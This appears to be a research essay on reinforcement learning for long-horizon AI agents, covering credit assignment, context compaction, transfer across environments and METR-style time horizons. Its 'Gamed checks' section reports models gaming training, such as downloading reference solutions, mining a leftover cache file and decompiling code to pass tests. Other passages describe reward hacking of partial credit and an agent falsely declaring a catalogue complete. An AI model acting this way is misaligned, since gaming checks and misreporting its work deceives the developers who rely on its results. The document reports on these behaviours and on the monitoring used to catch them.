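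A developer can create such comparisons deliberately by restarting from the middle of an attempt. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, work out where to restart. Under simplifying assumptions, the best share of training to spend on a state s is:

μ(s) ∝ d(s) × σ(s)

Here d(s) is how often the model reaches state s, and σ(s) is the standard deviation of the reward from that point on. If the model always fails or always succeeds from a state, σ(s) is zero and the model learns nothing from that state.

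Measuring σ directly would take many extra attempts, so the practical version, VSR, estimates it. It saves states from recent successful attempts. For a state a fraction α of the way through such an attempt, it estimates the chance of success p and the uncertainty σ as:

p = (1 − α) × p₀ + α

σ = √(p × (1 − p))

where p₀ is the success rate from the beginning of the task. If the model succeeds once in eight attempts, the estimate of σ is highest 43% of the way through. When the success rate rises to one in four, the best restart point moves back to 33%, and at one in two it reaches the beginning. The model thus practises the end of a task first and gradually takes on more of it.

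In Wang and colleagues' experiments, VSR beat both GiGPO and group relative policy optimization on most benchmarks while generating fewer tokens per update. The tests included hard mathematics and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The method needs at least one successful attempt to start from, which can come from an expert, and an environment that can return to an earlier state. A sandbox can easily be copied, but a market can't be reset, so restarting helps least with the projects whose feedback is slowest.

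Xu and colleagues instead check the intermediate results with *process verifiers*, fixed rules that test, for example, whether a quotation appears in its source or an equation is correct. The reward at step t is:

r_t = w × E (at the last step only) + (1 − w) × p_t

E is the score for the final answer, p_t is the score from the checks on step t, and w sets the balance between them. The first 50 updates use only E, and after that each group of attempts gets a random w between 0 and 1. On HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several documents, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 60.18%, compared with 57.73% when the reward depended only on the answer. The improvement is small. Each check also covers only the property it tests, so a quotation that passes a check for accuracy may still be irrelevant.

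Rewarding intermediate progress can also backfire. In the office-task project, Mehta and colleagues first rewarded *prefixes*, the parts of an attempt up to some intermediate point. The model got better at earning reward on the prefixes instead of completing the tasks, so the team went back to one reward for each full attempt. Explorer-Zero's formula could be exploited in a similar way. It counts a saved state even if the solver later undoes it, so an attempt that reaches every saved state and then ruins the final result earns the same reward as a success. Both cases support, on a small scale, Silver and Sutton's worry about early rewards.

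### When the context fills up

A long attempt can produce more text than the model can read at once. For the office tasks, the team moved large tool outputs, such as whole spreadsheets, into files that the agent could search. This saved space but took extra turns. The more general remedy is *compaction*, which replaces most of the history with a summary so the agent can continue.

Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, explain how Cursor trains its model to write these summaries:

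1. The agent works until its context reaches a fixed length.
2. The harness asks it to summarise what has happened.
3. The model thinks about what to keep and writes the summary.
4. The agent continues from the summary and a short record of its plan and remaining tasks.

A single attempt may include several summaries, and the final reward applies to all of them and to the agent's other actions. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to write summaries that keep what it needs later. Cursor compared this training with a carefully written summarising prompt thousands of tokens long. The trained model needed little more than a request to summarise, and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens instead of more than 5,000. The performance lost to summarising fell by half. In one test, an early version of the model worked for 170 turns to get the game *Doom* running on an unusual simulated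 processor, summarising more than 100,000 tokens of history in about 1,000.

The quality of the summaries affects how often the model succeeds. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) kept the coding model fixed and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The success rate on a standard set of software problems ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

Compaction also complicates credit assignment, because the training system handles the stretches between summaries as separate pieces of text. If it puts the final reward at the end of each piece, an action from early in the attempt looks much closer to the result than it was. Li and colleagues correct for this by reducing the advantage of each earlier piece:

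corrected advantage = (γλ)^N × advantage within the piece

N is the number of tokens the model wrote after that piece, and γλ, a number slightly below 1, controls how fast credit fades with distance. If γλ is 0.99999, a piece followed by 50,000 more tokens keeps about 61% of its credit.

With this training, a 106-billion-parameter GLM model solved 66.4% of the software problems, compared with 59.8% for the same model using compaction without the training. Better summaries explain only part of the difference, because the model also got the usual benefit of practising programming. Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models, later used the method for its much larger GLM-5.2.

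Cursor successfully trained a model to summarise using only the final result as the reward, even though a summary's benefit may come tens of thousands of tokens later. This is modest evidence that outcome rewards can teach actions with delayed effects, at least when the result arrives within the same attempt. *RECAP* (2026) points out that the signal is still indirect, because a summary's effect depends on many later actions and perhaps on further summaries. Its method adds a separate training signal for each summary.

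### Idle machines and unstable updates

Some attempts at a task finish in minutes while others take much longer. Methods that compare attempts within a group have to wait for the slowest one. Meanwhile, training on other attempts keeps updating the model, so by the time the group is complete, its text comes from an outdated version of the model. Compaction makes this worse because attempts with more summaries can run much longer than the rest.

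Z.ai responded by giving up group comparison. According to a company statement quoted in Wolfe's *Agentic RL*, GLM-5.2 learned from individual attempts using an older algorithm, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO). PPO trains a second model, the *critic*, to predict the reward from each point in an attempt. An action has a positive advantage if things turn out better than the critic predicted. The system can then update the model after each attempt without waiting for seven others. But the critic has to be accurate, which is hard when success depends on events far in the future. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, Z.ai reported that improvements to the whole system made reinforcement learning more than 2.3 times as fast for the next version, GLM-5.3.

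Cursor kept the groups and worked to reduce the delay. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that can replace the model's weights during an attempt, so that later tokens come from a newer version. Cursor also stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, a step used for DeepSeekMath. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, but four score 0.99 and four score 0.98 because they were slightly slower. Dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if four had been correct and four wrong, so the model would learn as much from a trivial difference in speed as from getting the task right.

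Small numerical errors can also ruin a training run. Cursor found that using faster but less exact division when compressing the model's calculations made training break down after roughly a hundred steps.

Each attempt also needs its own sandboxed computer. Wolfe quotes a team whose training launched 512 sandboxes at once and crashed the software that managed them. Cursor's system manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes in each cluster. It also saves copies of them during training so that it doesn't have to repeat a long attempt after a hardware failure. The length of episodes therefore depends partly on ordinary engineering, which companies can improve without solving credit assignment.

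### Gamed checks

An agent with internet access and a file system has many ways to pass a test without doing the work. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 did this more often during training than its predecessor, for example by downloading reference solutions from GitHub. Z.ai added a filter to flag suspicious tool calls and another language model to judge whether each flagged call was a shortcut. The system returned dummy data for blocked calls so that the attempt could continue.

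Cursor had similar trouble with tasks that it generated automatically. An agent removes a feature from a working codebase, the model in training has to rebuild it, and the codebase's existing tests check the result. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it found and decompiled Java code to reconstruct the programming interface of third-party software. Cursor found these cases by using other agents to monitor the training. Both shortcuts took considerable skill, which suggests that a set of checks becomes less reliable as the model improves. Longer tasks make this worse because they give the model more time to find a weakness and leave more activity to monitor.

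### What developers have disclosed

Developers publish much more about their methods than about the size of their training runs. The table compares four runs from 2026.

| Training run | Number of tasks | Length of an attempt | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks (Mehta and colleagues) | 363 | 80,000–100,000 tokens when successful | 10.0% to 27.5% on held-out tasks |
| Programming (Mehta and colleagues) | 1,700 | At most 262,144 tokens | 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE |
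| Composer 2 (Cursor) | Not stated | Not stated | 36.0% to 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Not stated | "Days" for some tasks, according to a news report | 50% better than GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's own benchmark |

Composer 2's improvement is measured against Kimi K2.5, the open model that Cursor started from, so it includes the effect of further pre-training on code. Cursor doesn't say in the main text of its report what share of the computation went to reinforcement learning. Cursor says Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many automatically generated tasks as Composer 2, but doesn't give either number.

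Cursor also reports that Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose during reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues had found that the best score usually falls in mathematics and simple programming. Agent training on varied tasks may therefore widen the range of problems a model can solve, as they had suggested. However, the evidence comes from a single company's run, and Cursor's tests were also programming tasks.

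The longest training episodes are the least documented. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that some of the model's training exercises "took days to complete", but doesn't say how many did or whether the agent worked continuously. A passage from Z.ai's announcement quoted by Constellation Research compares the tasks to "real units of expert work" but gives no duration. Surge AI (which carried out the first two runs in the table), Cursor and Z.ai have not published the running times of their longest episodes.

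For Surge AI's runs, writing 262,144 tokens at 100 tokens a second would take roughly 44 minutes, though some of those tokens are tool output that the model only reads. Waiting for tests and other tools could add hours. The same work might take a person a day or more, so a model can train on a day-long human task in an hour-long episode. But the best-documented training is much closer in scale to an afternoon's programming than to a month-long project.

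This gap makes it hard to explain why recent models do better on long tasks. Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to post-training, which included more varied tasks and, apparently, longer ones. To tell whether the longer tasks mattered, we would need to compare GLM-5.3 with a model trained only on the shorter ones, and Z.ai has not published that comparison.

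## What agent training carries to new environments and longer tasks

A developer who wants an agent that can work for ten hours could train it on one-hour tasks and hope the skill carries over. The programming run at Surge AI gives some evidence on whether this works. Before and after training, Mehta and colleagues tested the model on six outside benchmarks, including one whose tasks are far longer than any in the training set.

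### Six outside benchmarks

The model, Kimi K2.7 Code, had been trained on changes to existing codebases and on command-line tasks, always in the same simple harness. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved on a single attempt. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training had no effect.

| Benchmark | Main difference from the training tasks | Before | After | p-value |
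|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | None (same format) | 60.1 | 64.8 | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | Larger features | 31.0 | 43.4 | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | New harness | 67.4 | 82.0 | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4 | 12.1 | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Harder tasks, open internet | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | Builds that take hours, new harness | 5.0 | 25.0 | 0.089 |

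Terminal-Bench 4 is a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3, so the table covers five independent sets of tasks. The p-value across all five is below 0.001. The "before" scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 come from public leaderboards. When Mehta and colleagues ran the untrained model on DeepSWE themselves, it scored 26.5% instead of the leaderboard's 31.0%, so scores can shift by several points between set-ups. Without DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, the p-value is 0.02.

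SWE-Marathon is the most direct test of longer tasks. In each of its 20 tasks, the agent must build a complete system, such as a clone of a software product. It gets up to 10 hours, and experts estimate that the largest builds would take a person up to 400 hours. Kimi completed one build before training and five afterwards, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, a harness not used in its training. Nothing in the training resembled these builds in length or scope. But with only 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the change in completion rate runs from a loss of 3 percentage points to a gain of 42, and the five completed builds may not include the longest ones.

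A lower error rate per step could explain the gain without any special skill at long tasks. In the p^n model, halving the error rate per step raises a success rate of s to about √s. That would raise 5% to 22%, close to the 25% that Kimi reached on SWE-Marathon. It would also raise 67.4% to 82.1% and 1.4% to 11.8%, which almost exactly match the results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3. The gains on SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE were smaller than this formula predicts. Real builds aren't chains of independent steps, and many explanations could fit four extra successes. The simplest is that training made the model less error-prone in general, which helps a lot on tasks with many places to go wrong.

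### Four working habits

Mehta and colleagues compared the model's attempts at the same tasks before and after training, concentrating on tasks that only the trained model solved. They describe four changes in how the model worked.

After training, the model stopped missing requirements. One task listed 20 of them, and the eighteenth was that two functions be methods of a particular object. The untrained model wrote both functions but put them elsewhere, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them in the right place and passed all 137. During training, the model had lost some partial credit for every requirement it missed.

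The trained model also based its tests on the specification rather than on the code it had already written. Another task required default values to work in both named and unnamed functions. The untrained model's code handled only unnamed functions, and its tests covered only those. The trained model first tested the specification's example of a named function, then tried several other forms. During training, the tests that determined its reward were hidden, so its own tests were its best evidence of whether it would succeed.

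The model received no reward in training if it broke an existing feature, and afterwards it took more care to protect existing features. In a task about web pages whose contents jumped around while loading, the untrained model solved the problem partly by deleting two components it should have kept, whereas the trained model first noted what had to stay.

The last change was in how the model checked a result when it had no correct answer to compare with. The untrained model, asked to write a solver for a two-dimensional physics problem, treated the problem as effectively one-dimensional and tested its solver on data based on the same assumption. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and checked whether its solver recovered that solution from the input. In SWE-Marathon, the trained model had to write a program that decompresses files but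 had no compressed files to test it on, so it wrote a compressor first.

These habits would be useful in almost any long project, and the trained model followed them while taking fewer steps, with its median attempt on DeepSWE falling from 150 steps to 98. But Mehta and colleagues looked mainly at tasks that the trained model newly solved, and they don't report how often it showed the same habits on tasks it failed. Some of the habits probably matter more than others. In 84% of the untrained model's failures on DeepSWE, every existing feature still worked, so protecting those features better could have prevented at most 16% of the failures.

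### From office work to software

If training mainly improves working habits, practice in one profession should help in another. Surge AI's August 2026 training run provides a test, because none of its 363 office tasks involved software engineering. Mehta and colleagues found that the Qwen model's score on SWE-Bench Pro still rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, or about 42 more of the 731 tasks. The gain is about 2.6 standard errors, so it probably isn't due to which tasks the benchmark happens to contain.

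Other gains are harder to interpret. The score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, a difference of only two or three tasks. The largest gain outside the training environment, from 22.2% to 31.8%, was on Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and other computer work that shares some tools with it. The model also improved by 5.3 points on simulated customer service and by 3.5 points on a test of calling software functions.

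The study measured some of these habits across all 731 software tasks, including the failures. After training, the share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The share of retrieved text that it had already seen fell from 22.5% to 14.3%, and the average number of lines it added to a codebase fell from 416 to 112. The study found similar behaviour in office work. When asked to catalogue a library, the untrained model wrote a partial file of 44 books, read the file back and declared the catalogue complete. The trained model compared two views of the original workbook and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors.

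It isn't clear that reinforcement learning produced these changes. The model may have picked up some habits from Kimi K2.6, whose attempts it imitated in the warm-up, and the minimum reward for effort may have just taught it to try harder. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge both problems but did no training run that would separate these effects. A second and third pass over the same tasks made the model worse, which suggests that the number of different tasks limited training.

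Surge AI builds and sells training tasks, so it has a commercial interest in finding that they transfer. Each study also reports a single training run, and a repeat might come out differently. Mehta and colleagues cite *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, in which training in a simulated company improved results outside it, but that paper comes from the same group.

Both runs also started from tasks that required dozens of actions, so they don't test whether training on competition problems carries over to agent work. They support a narrower version of the first hypothesis, that practice on agent tasks of moderate length helps with longer ones. Another limitation is that a program could grade every outside task. A habit of checking work against a specification helps most when a specification exists, and many decisions in running a company have none.

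### When the rules of the environment change

On most of these benchmarks, the agent acted much as it had in training, by typing commands or calling tools and reading the results. Xi, Guo and colleagues also changed the available actions (*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, 2026). They trained each copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in one of five text environments, then tested it in all five. In WebShop the agent buys products, in SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine, and in TextCraft it makes items from the game *Minecraft*. ALFWorld is a simulated household, and BabyAI is a simple grid world. The table shows the percentage scores.

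| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

On average, the copies gained 41 points in the environment they trained in (in bold) and 3.4 points in the others. Fifteen of the 20 scores in unfamiliar environments rose, but most rose only a little. Skill carried over well to harder tasks within the same environment. A copy that trained only on the easier WebShop tasks improved from 17.4% to 77.5% on the harder ones.

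The largest gain in a new environment was on WebShop, where the model's score rose by more than 18 points after training in SearchQA. A change in how it searched plausibly explains the gain. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole shopping request into WebShop's search bar. Afterward, it searched for key details, as it had learned to do in SearchQA.

The worst result was the fall from 28.6% to 10.3% on WebShop after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the model came to depend on this list and struggled to choose valid actions in WebShop, which doesn't provide one. That dependence can't be the whole explanation, because a 3-billion-parameter model trained in BabyAI improved on WebShop, from 15.3% to 28.4%.

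Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found even less transfer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one environment at a time, choosing from WebShop, ALFWorld, the puzzle game Sokoban and the simulated science laboratory SciWorld. Its success rate in the other environments fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. Part of the drop was probably forgetting. The researchers had already trained the model a little in most of these environments so that it wouldn't fail every task, and it may have lost some of what it had learned there. The model in Xi and colleagues' study had no such earlier training.

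Liu and colleagues also asked which training environments least harm a model's performance in other environments. The table gives their results for the version of the model that could handle all four environments. I averaged the changes, which are in percentage points, over the three environments that the model didn't train in.

| Trained in | Text the agent sees at each step (characters) | Steps per attempt | Change in the same environment | Average change elsewhere |
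|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Liu and colleagues argue that two properties of a training environment affect how well an agent does in new ones: how much information it has to sift through, and how much planning the tasks require. Realism seems to matter much less, since training on an abstract puzzle harmed performance elsewhere less than training on a simulated household did. The evidence on planning is weak. They measured planning by the number of steps per attempt, counting each failure as 50 steps, and three of the four environments barely differ on this measure.

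The evidence on information is better because the researchers directly changed what information the agent received. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to what the agent saw, such as a remark that the wall was blue. This raised average success in other environments by 1 to 5 points in all six comparisons. The agent presumably learned to pick out what mattered instead of relying on the fixed format of one environment. But the model still did worse than before training in 14 of 15 tests, so the added text mostly reduced the loss caused by training. Thinking step by step also helped. After training in ALFWorld, the model scored 30.5% on WebShop with thinking and 1.0% without it.

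A developer can also add more environments. Xi and colleagues trained a model in all five, one after another, and it forgot little and did about as well as a model trained on a mixture of them. This is encouraging for Amodei's plan of broad training, but most of the benefit came from training in each environment directly, and a model can't practise in advance in every company or laboratory where someone might use it.

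### Which habits help

Agents transfer what they learn more easily when the subject changes but the way of acting stays the same. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on command-line tasks from eight areas and tested it on about 300 new tasks. The model solved 32.3% of the new tasks after supervised fine-tuning and 53.9% after reinforcement learning in all eight areas. With reinforcement learning in only two areas, debugging and systems work, it still solved 49.2%. Its success rate on data processing rose from 29.2% to 47.7%, although that run included no data-processing tasks.

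Yao and colleagues think reinforcement learning mainly teaches an agent when to use skills it already has. They tried to predict whether an attempt had succeeded, using either the skills that appeared in it or patterns of behaviour, such as exploring before acting or repeating failed commands. Given one successful and one failed attempt, they could identify the successful one 74% of the time from the behaviour patterns, but only about 55% of the time from the skills, which is hardly better than guessing. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning draws out existing abilities, but the test is crude, because an agent that used a search command may still have searched for the wrong thing.

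Two of the best predictors of success were checking the work before finishing and avoiding repetitive loops, so the researchers tried training for each habit directly. In one run, they rewarded checking, and the agent checked more often but didn't solve more tasks. In another, they penalised any turn whose command and output both nearly matched those of an earlier turn, and the agent's scores improved.

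The reward for checking failed, which is a reason for caution about Surge AI's explanation. The Qwen model ran formal tests in nearly twice as many attempts after its office training, but the extra testing may have accompanied better work without causing it. Running tests probably matters less than what they cover. The untrained Kimi model also tested its work often, but it chose tests that its code was bound to pass.

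Training can also carry bad habits to new tasks. When Yao and colleagues gave partial credit on tasks with unreliable checks, a model with a narrow supervised warm-up learned to satisfy some of the checks and then stop. Its training score rose while its scores on outside benchmarks fell. A broader warm-up prevented this. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers replaced an agent's task with a different one. In all three environments, ordinary reinforcement learning had made the agent more likely to continue actions that suited the old task. When the researchers also trained it to notice differences between tasks, its success rate in unfamiliar settings was 4 to 13 points higher.

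Reliable checks may matter more than a large number of tasks. Yao and colleagues' training method, River, started from TMax, a collection of about 15,000 automatically generated command-line tasks. An automated review found at least one fault in more than 60% of them, such as tests that didn't match the instructions. The team removed these, along with tasks that a strong model failed twice, which left about 3,500. Compared with models trained on the full collection, models trained on the smaller set gained on average about twice as much on one benchmark and 30% more on another. The results for the full collection come from its developers' report, so small differences in set-up may have contributed to the gap.

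### Whether the practice has to be long

None of these studies varied only the length of the training tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that length matters because short attempts show a model how to use commands but not how to revise a plan as evidence builds up. Its system, TerminalHorizon, generates long command-line tasks. An agent that had no part in writing a task tries to solve it, and the system rebuilds the task if the agent can skip some of the intended work, for example because the environment already contains the function it was supposed to write. The system then adds requirements that depend on the agent's earlier results.

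Zou and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, without reinforcement learning, to imitate 2,852 of a stronger model's attempts at these tasks. The stronger model's attempts averaged 53 turns, compared with between 4 and 16 for nine other collections. The training raised the Qwen model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 46.8% to 60.7%, and its score on AutomationBench, a test of business automation, rose from 5.5% to 17.2%.

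They also gave the model several research problems, each with a 12-hour limit. In one, it had to combine views from several cameras into a three-dimensional scene. The untrained model stopped after 12 minutes because its result scored well on a measure it had designed itself, which compared the scene with only one view. The trained model left out each view in turn, found that parts of the scene were missing, and improved its method. Its final result scored 27% higher on a hidden test. Long projects require this kind of persistence, but this is only one case, and the model may have learned it because its teacher was generally good, not because the attempts were long.

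*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) separated these factors better by varying how much of each long attempt a model learned to imitate. Models trained only on short opening stretches tended to stop too early, those trained on medium ones recovered well from errors, and those trained on the longest ones carried on for too long. Training on the first 12,000 tokens led to more solved tasks than training on the first 16,000. When the researchers kept only the later continuations to which the model assigned the highest probability, the number of successful attempts rose from 110 to 126. This resembles the finding in mathematics that training transfers better when the text is close to what the model would have written.

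The clearest comparison of short and long practice in reinforcement learning comes from robotics. *CRONOS* (2026) trained robot-control models either in ordinary episodes or in continuous stretches four times as long, then gave them four tasks in a row. Both kinds of training worked about equally well on the first task. On the second, one model succeeded 40% of the time after continuous training and 26% after ordinary training. By the fourth, continuous training had nearly doubled that model's success rate and tripled another's, compared with ordinary training. The advantage also appeared in sequences of tasks that the models hadn't practised.

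This fits the second hypothesis, which predicts that longer practice helps more as the work goes on. But the cause may be simpler than learning to plan ahead. A robot that always starts from a tidy scene never learns to deal with the mess it makes, just as the models that He and colleagues trained on single list operations never practised on the results of their own earlier steps.

### Sessions that never reset

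Software agents face the same problem when one session covers many tasks. Romain Froger and colleagues studied it in *No Reset* (2026), which Voss describes in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (2026). They turned two existing benchmarks into sequences in which the agent's conversation, files and mistakes carry over from one task to the next. Agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable on these sequences. Training on such sequences made them more reliable, including on kinds of task they hadn't trained on. Voss gives no figures for these effects, so they are hard to compare with the gains from ordinary agent training.

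Keeping earlier work can help agents as well as hurt them. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested agents in long data-analysis sessions and cleared the working environment partway through some of them. Clearing it helped agents that had been doing badly and hurt those that had been doing well. Agents also took about four fewer steps per request late in a session than early on because they relied on what they had already built, which could leave early errors unnoticed. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), agents working through a series of research tasks generally found useful solutions sooner when they kept their earlier work, but the effect on their final results varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 benefited so much that it nearly caught up with stronger models.

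Long sessions could also ease the shortage of information in rewards. *Connect the Dots* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on chains of tasks in a single environment, with a reward for each task. A chain of 50 tasks gives 50 rewards, so feedback per token doesn't have to fall as episodes get longer. But if an agent can solve each task from scratch, it gains nothing by remembering earlier ones, and the training may turn into ordinary practice on separate tasks. The tasks therefore need to depend on facts the agent can discover only by working in that environment.

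Even then, an agent would learn to accept a worse result on the first task to get a better one on the fiftieth only if training credited its early actions with the later rewards. This is the credit assignment problem again, although in a chain of checkable tasks the later rewards arrive within the same session.

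## Where frontier models stand on work with and without quick feedback

Most of the training experiments use open models, because researchers can control what those models practise. The leading companies' models are much more capable, so they better show what current training can achieve. They have become very good at long tasks whose results a program can check, but they do worse at tasks that call for judgment, even some short ones. The explanation for this differs under each of the three hypotheses.

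### METR's November update

Kinniment and colleagues reported on 20 November 2026 that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same work.

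The 27 hours may be an underestimate, because METR's human times exclude people who tried a task and failed. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, models' horizons rose by 28–47%, and a correction of that size would raise 27 hours to 35–40. If METR also gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

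Models did less well on the judgment tasks. They designed no evaluation that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Scoring an argument doesn't require hundreds of actions, so errors accumulating over a long task can't explain that weakness. Even so, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

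Checkability alone doesn't guarantee fast progress. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that a program can also score. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models have to solve the problems without external tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest speed-up would be hard to detect.

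### Tasks that researchers hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often its agents complete, without help, the tasks its own researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

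Models have had more reinforcement learning on code than on anything else, so the second of those figures is surprising. One possible reason is that code for serving models has to run fast and correctly on large, expensive systems, where a full test costs far more than an ordinary test suite. The tasks may also have been harder. The agents are useful despite the failures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

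An earlier post in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), explains how the company estimated agents' success rates between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded in each session, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. The analysis left out all sessions with uncertain outcomes. Research with slow feedback is especially likely to have an uncertain outcome, so the success rates probably provide little information about it. If the November estimates use the same rule, they have the same limitation.

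Someone also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced, although that could reflect what researchers choose to delegate as well as what agents can do.

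### Benchmark hours and working hours

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam estimates models' METR horizons from an index of benchmark scores and compares them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as the same models' horizon for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as their horizon inside Google. For the leading models of 1 September, the benchmark-based estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes.

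Naam's 26.7 hours looks too high for an 80% horizon, since METR's update found horizons of up to 27 hours at a success rate of only 50%. The 80% horizon was between a quarter and a third of the 50% horizon in METR's earlier data, as it would be under a constant hazard, which would make it roughly 7 to 9 hours now. OpenAI's internal 50% horizon must be somewhat under three hours, since agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. The table compares the two sets of figures.

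| Success rate | Horizon on METR's checkable tasks | Horizon on work inside OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Up to 27 hours | About 2.5 hours | About 11 |
| 80% | About 7–9 hours | About 12 minutes | About 34–43 |

The gap is large at both levels, but three or four times as large at 80%. This suggests that many of the failures at OpenAI have little to do with task length. If the agents succeeded on 80% of 12-minute tasks and failed at a constant rate after that, they would complete only about 4% of three-hour tasks, not 46%.

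Some of the tasks may have been impossible, as Naam's critics have suggested, for example because the request was unclear or the agent lacked access to a system. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed 80% of the time overall. Under a constant hazard, the impossible tasks would reduce its 80% horizon by about three quarters, but its 50% horizon by less than a quarter. The elevenfold gap at 50% is therefore the better guide to how much harder real work is.

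Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers needing tasks that a program can grade, which favours clear-cut work over the messier work people do in their jobs. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks would predict. The 50% data are less clear. If the hazard is constant, the rise from 23% to 46% means the horizon nearly doubled between March and October, whereas METR's trend implies almost a fourfold increase. But the hazard at OpenAI doesn't look constant, and if success falls with length as gradually as the October figures suggest, the same rise also means a fourfold increase. Researchers have also been delegating harder work over time, which would hide some of the agents' progress.

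### Why a checkable task helps twice

The opposite gap appears on software tasks that are easy to check. Ryan Greenblatt described it in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is short for software engineering). Greenblatt had expected models' time horizons on such tasks, if they needed few new ideas, to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. The ratio now seemed to be about 20, and Greenblatt thought more than 100 was plausible. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours at the time, so a ratio of 20 would give 240 hours, or six working weeks. Greenblatt thought the horizon for 90% reliability was much shorter.

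These judgments come from informal trials on very large projects. Greenblatt built a harness to coordinate several agents and gave it two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance on goals, measures and tools, and the agents then did what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of work. In one project, their program matched or beat a commercial product in some respects, although it had bugs and lacked some features.

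According to Greenblatt, checkability helps such an agent in two ways. During training, a developer can turn the check into a reward. During a real task, the agent can write its own tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat until its budget runs out. It can also have other agents write tests independently, so that one mistaken test does less damage. In the repair model, the tests raise the share of errors that the agent catches, so it can finish much longer tasks even if it makes mistakes just as often.

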